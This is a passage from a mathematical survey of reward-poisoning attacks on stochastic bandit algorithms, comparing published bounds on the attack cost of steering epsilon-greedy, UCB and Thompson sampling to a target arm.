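Liu and Shroff concluded from Theorem 4 that no stochastic bandit algorithm with low regret when unattacked can be immune to an attacker who acts after seeing the pulled arm. The calculation for UCB casts doubt on the theorem, but Proposition 1 of Rangi and colleagues supports the conclusion without it. That proposition applies to any algorithm with the stated regret guarantee, including one designed to resist poisoning, as long as the learner's only information is rewards that the attacker can alter.

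## How much more does the attack cost when the algorithm is unknown?

Knowing the learner's algorithm saves the attacker little against epsilon-greedy but a great deal against UCB. No attacker can prevent epsilon-greedy's forced exploration, but an attacker who knows UCB's formula can lower an arm's average reward so far that UCB stops pulling it for the rest of the run.

### The attack on epsilon-greedy

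The attacks in the previous section choose an amount to subtract from each reward. Jun and colleagues work on the learner's averages instead. Each time epsilon-greedy pulls a non-target arm $i$, their attacker makes the smallest non-negative alteration that gives

$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_\dagger(t) - 2\beta(N_\dagger(t)).$$

In rounds without exploration, epsilon-greedy pulls the arm with the highest average, so the attacker only has to keep the target's average highest. The term $2\beta(N_\dagger(t))$ is a margin in case the target's average falls later. As long as the confidence bounds hold, that average is now at most $\beta(N_\dagger(t))$ above $\mu_\dagger$ and will later be at most a smaller radius below it, so it can't fall by more than $2\beta(N_\dagger(t))$. The learner therefore pulls the target in every round in which it does not explore.

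The attacker applies the condition to the arm's whole record, so if an early alteration was larger than necessary, later ones are smaller. Liu and Shroff's ACE attack, which works without knowing the learning algorithm, does not compensate in this way.

After $N_i$ pulls of arm $i$, the total alteration to that arm is below

$$\big([g_i]_+ + \beta(N_i) + 3\beta(N_\dagger)\big)\,N_i .$$

With the usual exploration rate $\varepsilon_t = cK/t$, forced exploration gives each arm about $c\log T$ pulls. Since $N\beta(N)$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, the attack cost is

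$$\widehat O\Big(\sum_{i\neq\dagger}[g_i]_+\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}\Big),$$

where the hat means that the bound ignores factors of $\log\log T$. The attacker doesn't need to know $c$, although $c$ affects the cost.

Jun and colleagues simulated this attack on two arms with a gap of 0.1, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$. In 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times, compared with 6 without the attack. Forced exploration explains nearly all six pulls of the less-used arm in each case, since one initial pull plus random exploration should give each arm about five pulls. In 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each, the attack cost grew in proportion to $\log t$, and faster when the gap was larger. With very noisy rewards, it grew more like $\sqrt{\log t}$ at first, as the second term of the bound predicts.

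### The attack on UCB with a fixed margin

A slightly lower average isn't enough to keep UCB away from an arm, because the bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing. The attack on UCB therefore adds a constant $\Delta_0$, which is the fixed margin that ACE lacks. The attacker leaves the first $K$ rounds alone and afterwards makes the smallest alteration that gives

$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_\dagger(t-1) - 2\beta(N_\dagger(t-1)) - \Delta_0 .$$

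As the previous section noted, such a margin limits how often UCB returns. Each non-target arm gets at most

$$P = 2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

pulls, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the attack cost is at most

$$P\sum_{i\neq\dagger}\big([g_i]_+ + \Delta_0\big) + \sigma(K-1)\sqrt{32\,P\log\frac{\pi^2KP^2}{3\delta}} .$$

As in the oracle attack on UCB, a larger margin $\Delta_0$ lowers the total cost. Here the cost stops falling when $\Delta_0$ reaches about $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ and $P$ is close to its minimum. With $\Delta_0$ of order $\sigma$, the cost is of order $\log T$. An attacker who knows the horizon can reduce it to $\widehat O(K\sigma\sqrt{\log T})$ by choosing $\Delta_0$ of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$.

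The choice of $\Delta_0$ makes a large difference to the bound on the attack cost. For two arms with a gap of 1, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 10^6$ rounds, the bound is about 163 when $\Delta_0 = \sigma$ and about 9 when $\Delta_0 = 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T} \approx 1.1$.

Jun and colleagues say that when the horizon is known, an attack built for one algorithm can cost less than the oracle attack, although the oracle attack's cost is of the same order if it uses the larger margin described in the previous section.

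The attack on UCB is very uneven over time. Suppose that the arms in the example always give rewards of exactly 1 and 0, and that $\Delta_0 = \sigma$. UCB pulls each arm once, then pulls the better arm again in round 3. The target has only one pull by then, so $2\beta(1)$ is about 0.62 and the attacker must push the better arm's average down to −0.72. The arm's first reward was an unaltered 1, so the attacker must lower the second from 1 to −2.45, an alteration of 3.45. UCB doesn't pull that arm again until about round 130,000. By then the target has so many pulls that $2\beta(N_\dagger)$ is almost zero and only the margin of 0.1 is left, so UCB pulls the better arm dozens of times in quick succession. By round 1,000,000 it has pulled that arm about 118 times, at a total attack cost of about 130.

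A larger margin can postpone the return beyond the end of the run. With $\Delta_0 = 0.3$, the same arithmetic delays it by more than 100 million rounds. In one simulation of $10^7$ rounds by Jun and colleagues, UCB pulled the target in all but two rounds under attack, but only 156 times without the attack. The total alteration to the rewards rose sharply near the beginning and then grew slowly.

### A margin that grows with each pull

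Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know the horizon could also keep the attack cost below $\log T$. Zuo showed that this is possible against UCB in a paper that first appeared in 2020. The published version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), adds an attack on Thompson sampling.

Zuo replaces the constant $\Delta_0$ by a margin that grows exponentially with the number of pulls. When UCB pulls a non-target arm $i$ for the $n$th time, the attacker makes the smallest non-negative alteration that gives

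$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_\dagger(t) - 2\beta(N_\dagger(t)) - 3\sigma e^{n}.$$

After $n$ pulls of the arm, UCB's bonus for it is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$, which exceeds the margin only when $\log t > n e^{2n}$. This happens at about round 1,600 for $n = 1$ and about round $10^{47}$ for $n = 2$, so in practice UCB will not pull the arm a third time.

In general, the bonus is never more than $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, and the margin reaches this level once $n \ge \tfrac12\log\log T$. UCB then has no reason to return before round $T$, so each non-target arm gets only $O(\log\log T)$ pulls. The last margin is at most a factor of $e$ above $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, because the attacker raises the margin by one step at a time and stops when UCB stops returning. Multiplying by the number of pulls and adding up over the arms gives an attack cost of

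$$\widehat O\Big(K\sigma\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_{i\neq\dagger}[g_i]_+\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $T$ at once. The attacker never has to choose a margin for a particular horizon, because a longer run only matters if UCB comes back, and each return triggers a larger margin. The base $e$ isn't essential. With any $\theta > 1$ in its place, UCB still makes at most about $\log\log T/(2\log\theta)$ pulls of each non-target arm. Zuo also proves nearly matching lower bounds.

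Zuo compared the two attacks on UCB over a million rounds with two arms:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Gap | Cost of the fixed-margin attack | Cost of the growing-margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 |

The formulas fit the second row well. The fixed-margin figure agrees with the estimate of 130 above, which suggests that Zuo used $\Delta_0 = \sigma$. The growing-margin figure is the cost of altering a single reward, which is 2.44 (1 for the gap, 0.62 for $2\beta(1)$ and 0.82 for $3\sigma e$). In Zuo's simulations no learner pulled the non-target arm more than twice.

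The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the growing margin, since an attacker who knew the horizon would use a larger $\Delta_0$. The bound of 9 calculated above is already far below 129.4. Most of the reduction comes from making the margin large enough, and exponential growth lets the attacker do this without knowing $T$.

### Thompson sampling

Zuo's version of Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_i(t)$ and variance $1/N_i(t)$, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The attacker now has to guard against lucky draws as well as against noisy rewards. At the $n$th pull of a non-target arm it enforces

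$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_\dagger(t) - 2\beta(N_\dagger(t)) - 4e^{n} - \sqrt{8\log\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}} .$$

With high probability, every draw up to round $t$ stays within $\sqrt{2\log(\pi^2Kt^2/3\delta)}$ of the average it comes from. A draw for a non-target arm can beat the target's draw only if the two deviations together cover the distance between the averages. Once $n$ reaches $\tfrac12\log\log t$, the last two terms of the condition are at least twice the largest deviation, so this no longer happens. The learner again pulls each non-target arm $O(\log\log T)$ times, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, and the attack cost is

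$$\widehat O\Big(K\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_{i\neq\dagger}[g_i]_+ + K(\sigma+1)\sqrt{\log\tfrac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ doesn't multiply $\sqrt{\log T}$, because Thompson sampling's draws have the same spread however noisy the rewards are. The effect shows in Zuo's simulations with a gap of 1, where raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 2 increased the cost of attacking Thompson sampling from 13.9 to 25.0, and the cost of attacking UCB from 2.4 to 30.7. The 13.9 fits somewhat smaller constants than those in the condition above, and Zuo's proof of the cost bound also uses these smaller constants. Under the condition as printed, the first alteration alone would cost nearly 19.

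### ACE against the tailored attacks

Liu and Shroff compared ACE with the two attacks of Jun and colleagues. They used two arms with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\Delta_0 = \sigma$ and various gaps, and ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds. ACE's attack cost was slightly higher than the tailored attack's on epsilon-greedy and much higher on UCB. Liu and Shroff explain that epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling settle on an arm quickly, while UCB keeps exploring.

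A noiseless calculation with a gap of 1 shows the rough size of these costs. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ pulls the better arm about six times in 100,000 rounds. The tailored attack then costs about 6, because it corrects its early excess, and ACE costs about 8. UCB pulls the better arm about 130 times under ACE, which costs roughly 140. The tailored attack on UCB costs about 3.5 if UCB has not returned to the better arm by round 100,000, and about 100 if it has. In noisy trials, the noise in the first few rewards determines which case occurs.

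This test understates how much more an attack costs when the attacker doesn't know the learner is UCB, because it predates Zuo's attack. Zuo's attack would cost about 2.4 in the same setting, so ACE's cost is nearly 60 times as high.

Liu and Shroff had no online attack designed for Thompson sampling to compare ACE with, but they found that ACE's attack cost was lower against Thompson sampling than against UCB. A calculation like the one that gave $T^{9/16}$ pulls for UCB in the previous section shows why. After $n$ pulls of the better arm, ACE has pushed that arm's average about $4\sigma\sqrt{\log n/n}$ below the target's. If the learner's draws have standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the probability of a draw high enough for the better arm to be chosen is roughly $n^{-8}$, so the number of pulls grows only as $T^{1/9}$ and stays below ten in a million rounds.

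Zuo's version of Thompson sampling would respond very differently because its draws have standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the noise. The probability is therefore roughly $n^{-8\sigma^2}$, and the number of pulls grows as $T^{1/(1+8\sigma^2)}$. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the exponent is about 0.93. The learner would pull the better arm tens of thousands of times in a million rounds, and ACE would have to alter the reward each time. An attacker who knew the version could steer the same learner with an attack cost of 13.9, so knowing the algorithm's name is not always enough.

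The next table compares the bounds. All of these attackers see each pulled arm and its reward, and know $\sigma$ and $K$. The bounds omit constants and factors of $\log\log T$.

| Learner | Attack | Attack cost | What the attacker must know about the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Jun and colleagues | $\sum[g_i]_+\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ | That it is epsilon-greedy, but not its exploration rate |
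| Epsilon-greedy | ACE | $\sum([g_i]_+ + 4\beta(1))\log T$ | That its clean regret is logarithmic |
| UCB | Jun and colleagues, $\Delta_0$ of order $\sigma$ | $\sum[g_i]_+\log T + \sigma K\log T$ | That it is UCB, and the size of its bonus |
| UCB | Jun and colleagues, $\Delta_0$ of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ | The same, and the horizon |
| UCB | Zuo | $\sigma K\sqrt{\log T} + \sum[g_i]_+$ | That it is UCB, and the size of its bonus |
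| UCB | ACE | Stated as for epsilon-greedy, but about $T^{9/16}$ or more by calculation | That its clean regret is logarithmic |
| Thompson sampling | Zuo | $K\sqrt{\log T} + \sum[g_i]_+ + K(\sigma+1)\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)}$ | That it is Thompson sampling, and the spread of its draws |
| Thompson sampling | ACE | Stated as for epsilon-greedy, but a power of $T$ by calculation | That its clean regret is logarithmic |

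The same trade-off appears when the attacker plants fake records instead of altering real ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a general theorem for learners that pull an arm at most $B$ more times after its average falls behind. The number of fake records in the theorem grows with $B$, because genuine rewards from those extra pulls dilute the fake ones. An attacker who knows that the learner is UCB can plant enough records to prevent any further pulls, which makes $B$ effectively zero.

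The saving against UCB depends on the learner accepting very large alterations. On the news site, where $\sigma = 1/2$, Zuo's first alteration would have to bring an article's average more than 4 below the target's, although clicks are only 0 or 1. If altered rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't lower an arm's average more than $\mu_\dagger$ below the target's without also raising the target's rewards. UCB then pulls each other arm a number of times proportional to $\log T$, whatever the attacker knows. Setting every non-target reward to zero already achieves a cost of this order. So when rewards are bounded and the target is well above the minimum, hiding the algorithm affects only the constant in front of the logarithm. Zeng and colleagues obtain the same order, $K\log T$, for the number of bounded fake records that an attacker must plant before UCB starts.

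### What if the attacker guesses the wrong algorithm?

An attacker might guess the algorithm instead of using an attack that works without knowing it. Zuo doesn't work out what happens if the attack on UCB meets epsilon-greedy, but a rough calculation is short. Let the margin after $n$ pulls be $3\sigma\theta^n$. Every condition that the UCB attack enforces also keeps the target's average on top, so the attack still steers epsilon-greedy. However, forced exploration still produces about $c\ln T$ pulls of each non-target arm, and the attacker raises the margin every time. The final margin is about

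$$3\sigma\,\theta^{\,c\ln T} = 3\sigma\,T^{\,c\ln\theta},$$

so the attack cost grows as $T^{c\ln\theta}\log T$. For $\theta = e$ and $c = 1$ this is $T\log T$, which is no longer sublinear.

The increase in attack cost is modest when the base $\theta$ is small. For $\theta = 1.1$, $c = 1$ and $T = 10^6$, there are about 14 forced pulls, and the factor $\theta^n$ is only about 3.7 by the end of the horizon. The next table gives estimates for this horizon with two arms, a gap of 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$.

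| Margin after $n$ pulls | Attack cost on UCB | Attack cost on epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ (fixed) | 130 | 15 |
| $3\sigma \cdot 1.1^n$ | 9 | 29 |
| $3\sigma e^n$ | 2.4 | 4 million |

The last figure also varies a lot from run to run because the number of forced pulls is random. Three more forced pulls than expected multiply it by about 20.

The opposite mistake is to use the epsilon-greedy attack on UCB. That attack has no fixed margin, and its term $2\beta(N_\dagger)$ shrinks about as fast as UCB's bonus for the target. If both arms' pulls grow in proportion to $t$, the two UCB scores balance when

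$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{N_i}} = \frac{3+4}{\sqrt{N_\dagger}},$$

which gives $N_\dagger \approx 5.4\,N_i$. In the long run UCB would pull the better arm in about 15% of rounds, and the attacker would have to keep altering its rewards. The attack misses the target-arm criterion and has a linear cost.

An attacker who knows only that the learner is one of the three standard algorithms can avoid both mistakes by using a fixed positive margin, which should work against all three at a cost of order $\log T$. A margin proportional to $n$ is a compromise. It leads to about $(\log T)^{1/3}$ pulls and a cost of order $(\log T)^{2/3}$ against UCB, and it raises the cost only to order $(\log T)^2$ against epsilon-greedy.

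## What is the least that any successful attacker must spend?

A lower bound on the attack cost must hold for every attack, including one by an attacker who knows the algorithm, the mean rewards and the horizon $T$. Jun and colleagues left such bounds to future work, along with the case where rewards must stay within a fixed range. Zuo later proved that steering UCB to a target arm requires an attack cost of at least order $\sqrt{\log T}$, while Rangi and colleagues proved that forcing linear regret on UCB requires at least order $\log T$. The two results are compatible because Zuo's attacker can report any number as a reward, while Rangi and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1.

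Zuo's bounds concern two arms, a better arm with mean $\mu_1$ and the target arm with mean $\mu_\dagger$. In this part, the gap between the means is $g = \mu_1 - \mu_\dagger > 0$, and $N_1$ and $N_\dagger$ are the numbers of pulls of the two arms.

### UCB at the target's last pull

Suppose an attack works, so that UCB pulls the better arm in only a small share of the rounds. Let $t$ be the last round in which UCB pulls the target. This round is close to $T$, and UCB chose the target in it, so the target had the higher score:

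$$\hat\mu_\dagger + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_\dagger}} \;\ge\; \hat\mu_1 + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_1}} .$$

The target has nearly $T$ pulls by then, so its bonus is almost zero. Ignoring noise, the attacker must therefore have lowered the better arm's average by about $g + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N_1}$. Lowering an average over $N_1$ pulls by that amount costs

$$N_1\left(g + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N_1}}\right) = g N_1 + 3\sigma\sqrt{N_1\log T}.$$

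Raising the target's average instead doesn't help, because the same total change in rewards moves an average over $N_\dagger$ pulls much less than it moves an average over $N_1$ pulls.

Both terms grow with $N_1$, so the attack cost is lowest when UCB pulls the better arm only once, the fewest pulls possible because UCB starts by trying every arm. With a gap of 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a million rounds, the formula gives a cost of 2.1 for one pull, 13.5 for ten pulls and 130 for 118 pulls. The last figure matches the cost of Jun and colleagues' attack with a fixed margin of $\sigma$. Zuo's own attack costs 2.4, close to the minimum of 2.1.

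With noise, the attacker may be lucky and see unusually low rewards from the better arm. Zuo's theorem allows for this. It assumes Gaussian rewards and a large $T$. If the attack cost is below

$$g + 0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T} - 1,$$

then with probability 0.9 UCB pulls the better arm more than $T/26$ times. The coefficient falls from 3 to 0.22 because the confidence radii can offset most of the bonus. In the example above, the theorem guarantees a cost of only 0.08, so it is informative about the growth rate and not about the actual cost.

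The published proof has an arithmetic error. When the better arm has $T/26$ pulls, the target's bonus is a fifth of the better arm's, so the two bonuses differ by $2.4\,\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_1}$. The proof uses 2.8 instead of 2.4, and with the correct number the confidence radii can cancel the whole difference. The theorem still holds for large $T$. If the better arm has at most $T/50$ pulls, enough of the bonus remains to give the coefficient 0.22. If it has between $T/50$ and $T/26$ pulls, the attacker must spend an amount proportional to $T$ just to close the gap.

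The same comparison covers attackers who only want linear regret. Such an attacker needs UCB to pull the target in some fixed share of the rounds. If the better arm has relatively few pulls when the target is last pulled, the attack cost is again of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. If the better arm's number of pulls is proportional to $T$ by then, the attack cost is also proportional to $T$.

Zuo's attack exceeds the lower bound by at most a factor of order $\log\log T$, and it works without knowing the horizon $T$. An attacker who knows $T$ can avoid this factor. In the attack described in Zuo's 2020 draft, when UCB first pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers that arm's average to slightly more than $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ below the target's, and UCB never pulls it again. Zuo suggests, but does not prove, that the extra factor comes from not knowing the horizon.

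### Thompson sampling and lucky draws

The 2024 version of Zuo's paper adds a bound for Thompson sampling with draws of standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N_i}$. If the attack cost is at most $g + 0.1\sqrt{\log T}$ and $T$ is large, then with probability 0.81 the learner pulls the better arm more than $T/10$ times.

The proof analyzes the learner over two periods. Between rounds $T/5$ and $T/2$, an attacker with this budget can push the better arm's average at most $0.1\sqrt{\log T}$ standard deviations of a draw below the target's. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much with probability about $T^{-0.005}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and Zuo uses the more cautious $T^{-0.1}$. Over these rounds, the learner is very likely to pull the better arm at least $T^{0.8}$ times by chance.

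In the second half of the run, the attacker's whole budget is spread over at least $T^{0.8}$ of these pulls and hardly moves the average. The learner then pulls the better arm with probability above 0.4 in every round. To succeed, an attacker has to push the average so low that lucky draws almost never occur.

The constant 0.1 is very conservative. Over a million rounds, $0.1\sqrt{\log T}$ is 0.37, and a draw exceeds the mean by 0.37 standard deviations more than a third of the time. With a gap of 1, the bound is 1.37, while the cost of Zuo's attack was 13.9 in simulation at $\sigma = 0.1$. $\sqrt{\log T}$ is not multiplied by $\sigma$ in either the bound or the cost of that attack.

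### Epsilon-greedy and forced exploration

An attacker can limit the better arm to one or two pulls against UCB and Thompson sampling, but not against epsilon-greedy. With two arms and an exploration rate of $2c/t$, epsilon-greedy pulls each arm about $c\log T$ times through forced exploration alone.

Consider the last round without exploration in which the learner pulls the target. The target must have the higher average in that round, so the attacker must have lowered the better arm's average by about $g$. By then the better arm has about $c\log T$ pulls, so the cost is about $c\,g\log T$. In Zuo's theorem, if the cost is at most

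$$\frac{c\,g\log T}{6}$$

and $T$ is large, then with probability 0.8 the learner pulls the better arm more than $T/4$ times. The 6 combines a factor of 2, in case exploration produces fewer pulls than expected, and a factor of 3 for noise.

The lemma that limits the number of exploration pulls applies only when $\sum_{t\le T} c/t \ge 16\log 40 \approx 59$, which for $c = 1$ takes about $10^{25}$ rounds. The underlying estimate is useful at much shorter horizons. In a million rounds, the learner makes about 14 forced pulls of the better arm, so with a gap of 1 the attacker must spend about 14, compared with 2.1 against UCB.

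From such comparisons, Zuo's 2020 draft concludes that UCB is perhaps the easiest of the common algorithms to exploit. That holds when the horizon is long or the noise is small compared with the gap. If the noise is ten times the gap and $c = 1$, $g\log T$ exceeds $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ only when $\log T$ is above 900, which no real system will reach. In Zuo's simulations with $\sigma = 1$ and a gap of 0.1, the attack cost for UCB was 14.5. For epsilon-greedy, forced exploration alone would lead to an attack cost of about 1.4, although an attacker who had to estimate the means would need more.

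### UCB's minimum number of pulls

Rangi and colleagues study UCB with the bonus $\sqrt{8\log t/N_i}$ and rewards that lie between 0 and 1 both before and after the attacker alters them. Their Lemma 1 shows that if $t_0/(\log t_0)^2 \ge 36K^2$, this learner pulls every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times in every run of $t \ge t_0$ rounds. The bound holds for any rewards in that range, even if an attacker chooses all of them.

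The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that by round $t$ some $k$ arms have fewer than $\log(t/2)$ pulls each. Divide the rounds from $t/2$ to $3t/4$ into $k\log(t/2)$ blocks of equal length. There are more blocks than pulls of the neglected arms, so in at least one block UCB pulls none of them. Throughout that block, each neglected arm has a score above

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\log(t/2)}{\log(t/2)}} = \sqrt 8 \approx 2.83,$$

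since its average can't be negative. Any other arm with more than $8\log(3t/4)$ pulls has an average of at most 1 and a bonus below 1, so its score is below 2 and UCB won't choose it. Each of these arms can therefore receive at most $8\log(3t/4)+1$ pulls in the block. The block has $t/(4k\log(t/2))$ rounds, which for $t \ge t_0$ is more than all those pulls together. Some rounds would have no arm to pull, which is impossible.

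With two arms, $t_0$ is about 13,000. After a million rounds, the lemma guarantees at least 14 pulls of each arm. The true minimum is higher, because even if one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the two arms' scores are equal only when UCB has pulled the worse arm about 108 times.

### From minimum pulls to sublinear regret

Theorem 1 of Rangi and colleagues uses the lemma to show that a small attack can't do much harm. Let $\Delta_i$ now be the gap between the best arm $i^*$ and arm $i$. Take $0 < \epsilon < 1$ and $\alpha > 0$ with $\alpha\epsilon \le 1/2$. Write $\Delta_{\max}$ for the largest of these gaps. If the attack cost is at most $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ and $T$ is large enough, then the regret of UCB is at most a constant times

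$$\Delta_{\max}\,T^{1-\alpha\epsilon} \;+\; \log T\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

which is sublinear.

The derivation is easier to follow with a single number $b$ between 0 and 1 in place of $1-\alpha\epsilon$. Write off the first $2T^b$ rounds, which add at most $2T^b\Delta_{\max}$ to the regret. After that, the lemma guarantees every arm at least $\log(t/2) \ge b\log T$ pulls. Let the attack budget $C$ be at most $b\log T$. The attacker can shift arm $i$'s average by at most $C/N_i$, which is now at most 1, and a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than its square root. Therefore

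$$\frac{C}{N_i} \le \sqrt{\frac{C}{N_i}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} .$$

UCB's bonus is 2.83 times the last expression. Even if the attacker shifts the average by that full expression, 1.83 times the expression remains to cover noise, which is enough for the usual analysis of UCB. In the remaining rounds, the learner pulls each suboptimal arm $O(\log T/\Delta_i^2)$ times, and adding the excluded rounds gives the theorem.

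The paper summarizes this result as showing that UCB withstands any contamination of $o(\log T)$, which is slightly stronger than Theorem 1. For example, $\log T/\log\log T$ is $o(\log T)$, but it eventually exceeds $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ for every fixed $\epsilon$. The derivation above covers such budgets too, since it works for any budget up to $b\log T$ with $b < 1$. For fixed gaps, an attacker with a budget of $\tfrac12\log T$ can't push UCB's regret above order $\sqrt T$.

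Theorem 1 limits the cost in every run, whereas the upper bound for the attack that sets rewards to zero limits the expected cost. Rangi and colleagues connect the two with Markov's inequality. If the expected cost is $o(\log T)$, the probability that the cost exceeds $\tfrac12\log T$ goes to zero, so expected regret is still sublinear. This is the best possible result for expected cost, because an attacker could decide before the run to attack with only a small constant probability. That multiplies the expected cost by the same constant and still leaves expected regret linear.

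### One large alteration or many small ones

A result that Zeng and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper on fake data explains the different growth rates. Suppose that an arm has $N$ pulls and its average is $3\sigma\delta_0$ below the target's, plus an allowance for noise. With high probability, UCB then leaves the arm alone until at least round $e^{N\delta_0^2}$. To keep UCB away until round $T$, the attacker needs

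$$N\delta_0^2 \ge \log T.$$

An attacker who can report any number can take $N = 1$ and $\delta_0 = \sqrt{\log T}$, so its cost grows as $\sqrt{\log T}$. If rewards have a lower limit, $\delta_0$ can't exceed some constant, so $N$ has to grow as $\log T$. Each of these $N$ pulls must be altered, so the cost also grows as $\log T$.

On the news site from earlier sections, visitors click on the better article 30% of the time and on the target 20% of the time. The next table shows the attack cost of keeping UCB on the target, with $\sigma = 1/2$ and the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$. Each time the better article is displayed, the attacker reports the lowest reward allowed. We assume that averages equal the true means. In the first row, the attacker chooses a reward just low enough that the effect of one alteration lasts until the horizon.

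| Lowest reward allowed | Displays of the better article, $T = 10^6$ | Attack cost, $T = 10^6$ | Displays of the better article, $T = 10^{12}$ | Attack cost, $T = 10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 5.7 | 1 | 8.0 |
| −1 | 22 | 29 | 44 | 57 |
| 0 | 736 | 221 | 1,555 | 466 |

If rewards have no lower limit, the attacker reports a reward of about −5.4 for the first display, and UCB doesn't show the article again in a million visits. If the lower limit is 0, the attacker can only report that nobody clicks on the article. The article's average is then 0.2 below the target's, and UCB keeps showing it until its bonus has shrunk to about 0.2, which takes 736 displays. Squaring the horizon doubles $\log T$, which roughly doubles the total change the attacker must make to the rewards when they have a lower limit, but raises it by only about 40% when they don't.

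The two papers also use different bonuses, but this doesn't cause the discrepancy, since the proof of Lemma 1 works for either bonus with different constants. Rangi and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker may need only $\sqrt{\log T}$ when rewards are unbounded.

The lower limit matters even more when the target's own mean is close to it. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues proved a lower bound for attackers who plant fake records before the learner starts, when its history contains few genuine records. Let $d$ be the distance between the target's mean and the lowest possible reward. To make UCB choose the target in every later round, the attacker needs a number of records of at least order

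$$\frac{K\log T}{\max\{d,\ (K\log T/T)^{1/3}\}^2}.$$

For a fixed $d$ this is of order $K\log T$. As $d$ approaches zero, it rises to $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$.

This proof also looks at the end of the run, when about $T$ genuine rewards have diluted the fake ones. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the target's mean is 0, giving the target an average of $\rho$ at round $T$ takes about $\rho T$ fake records with a reward of 1. Each other arm needs about $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records with a reward of 0 before its bonus falls below $\rho$. The attacker therefore has to minimise

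$$\rho T + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

For two arms, $\sigma = 1/2$ and a million rounds, a successful attacker needs at least about 59,000 records. If the target has a 20% click rate instead, fewer than 800 are enough.

### What the bounds imply for an attacker who does not know the algorithm

An attack that succeeds on every learner with logarithmic clean regret must succeed on epsilon-greedy, which requires total reward corruption of at least order $g\log T$. No fixed multiple of $\log T$ is enough for the whole class, because epsilon-greedy with a larger $c$ still has logarithmic regret but requires proportionally more corruption.

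Liu and Shroff state an upper bound of order $\log T$ on ACE's attack cost against every such learner. If that bound held, ACE would be order-optimal in the worst case, meaning that no victim-agnostic attack could improve on its growth rate for all these learners. ACE comes close to the minimum against epsilon-greedy, but the earlier calculation put its cost against UCB at $T^{9/16}$ or more. The oracle attack reaches order $\log T$ against every learner in the class, but the attacker must know the means. With rewards between 0 and 1, setting every non-target reward to zero reaches the same order without that knowledge, provided the target's mean is well above 0. This attack is order-optimal in $T$ even against UCB, since Theorem 1 rules out a slower growth rate there.

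With unbounded rewards, victim-agnostic attacks might also have to pay more than necessary on UCB. Neither Liu and Shroff nor Zuo nor Rangi and colleagues prove this, and in its simplest form the claim is false. The oracle attack uses no knowledge of the algorithm. With a margin of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ it costs about $g + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ against UCB, which is the order of Zuo's lower bound. It also steers epsilon-greedy, at a cost of about

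$$c\log T\,\big(g + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}\big),$$

or order $(\log T)^{3/2}$. For a gap of 1, $\sigma = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and a million rounds, this is 2.1 against UCB and about 30 against epsilon-greedy, where the minimum is about 14. In this case the attacker overpays on epsilon-greedy and not on UCB.

An attacker who sees every pull might avoid changing rewards more than necessary against either UCB or epsilon-greedy. UCB is deterministic, so the attacker could start with Zuo's attack and check each pull against UCB's formula. Epsilon-greedy would soon explore in a round where UCB would not, and the attacker could then switch to a constant margin before altering that reward. The total change to the rewards would be of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ against UCB and $\log T$ against epsilon-greedy. The check requires a guess at the exact size of UCB's bonus, so a proof that attackers must change rewards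 more when they don't know the algorithm would have to consider a whole family of UCB variants. None of these papers settles whether one attack can keep the total change within a constant factor of the smallest possible for every learner with logarithmic regret.

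## What can an attacker do with less access to the learner's data?

In the attacks so far, the attacker sees every pull and can rewrite every reward. Few people outside the company that runs the learner have that much access. A seller with a few hundred fake accounts, for example, can add reviews but can't edit anyone else's. The next table lists six more limited kinds of access and the attack cost, omitting constants, of steering UCB to a target arm with mean $\mu_\dagger$ under each.

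| Position | What the attacker sees | What it can change | Must it know the algorithm? | Cost against UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
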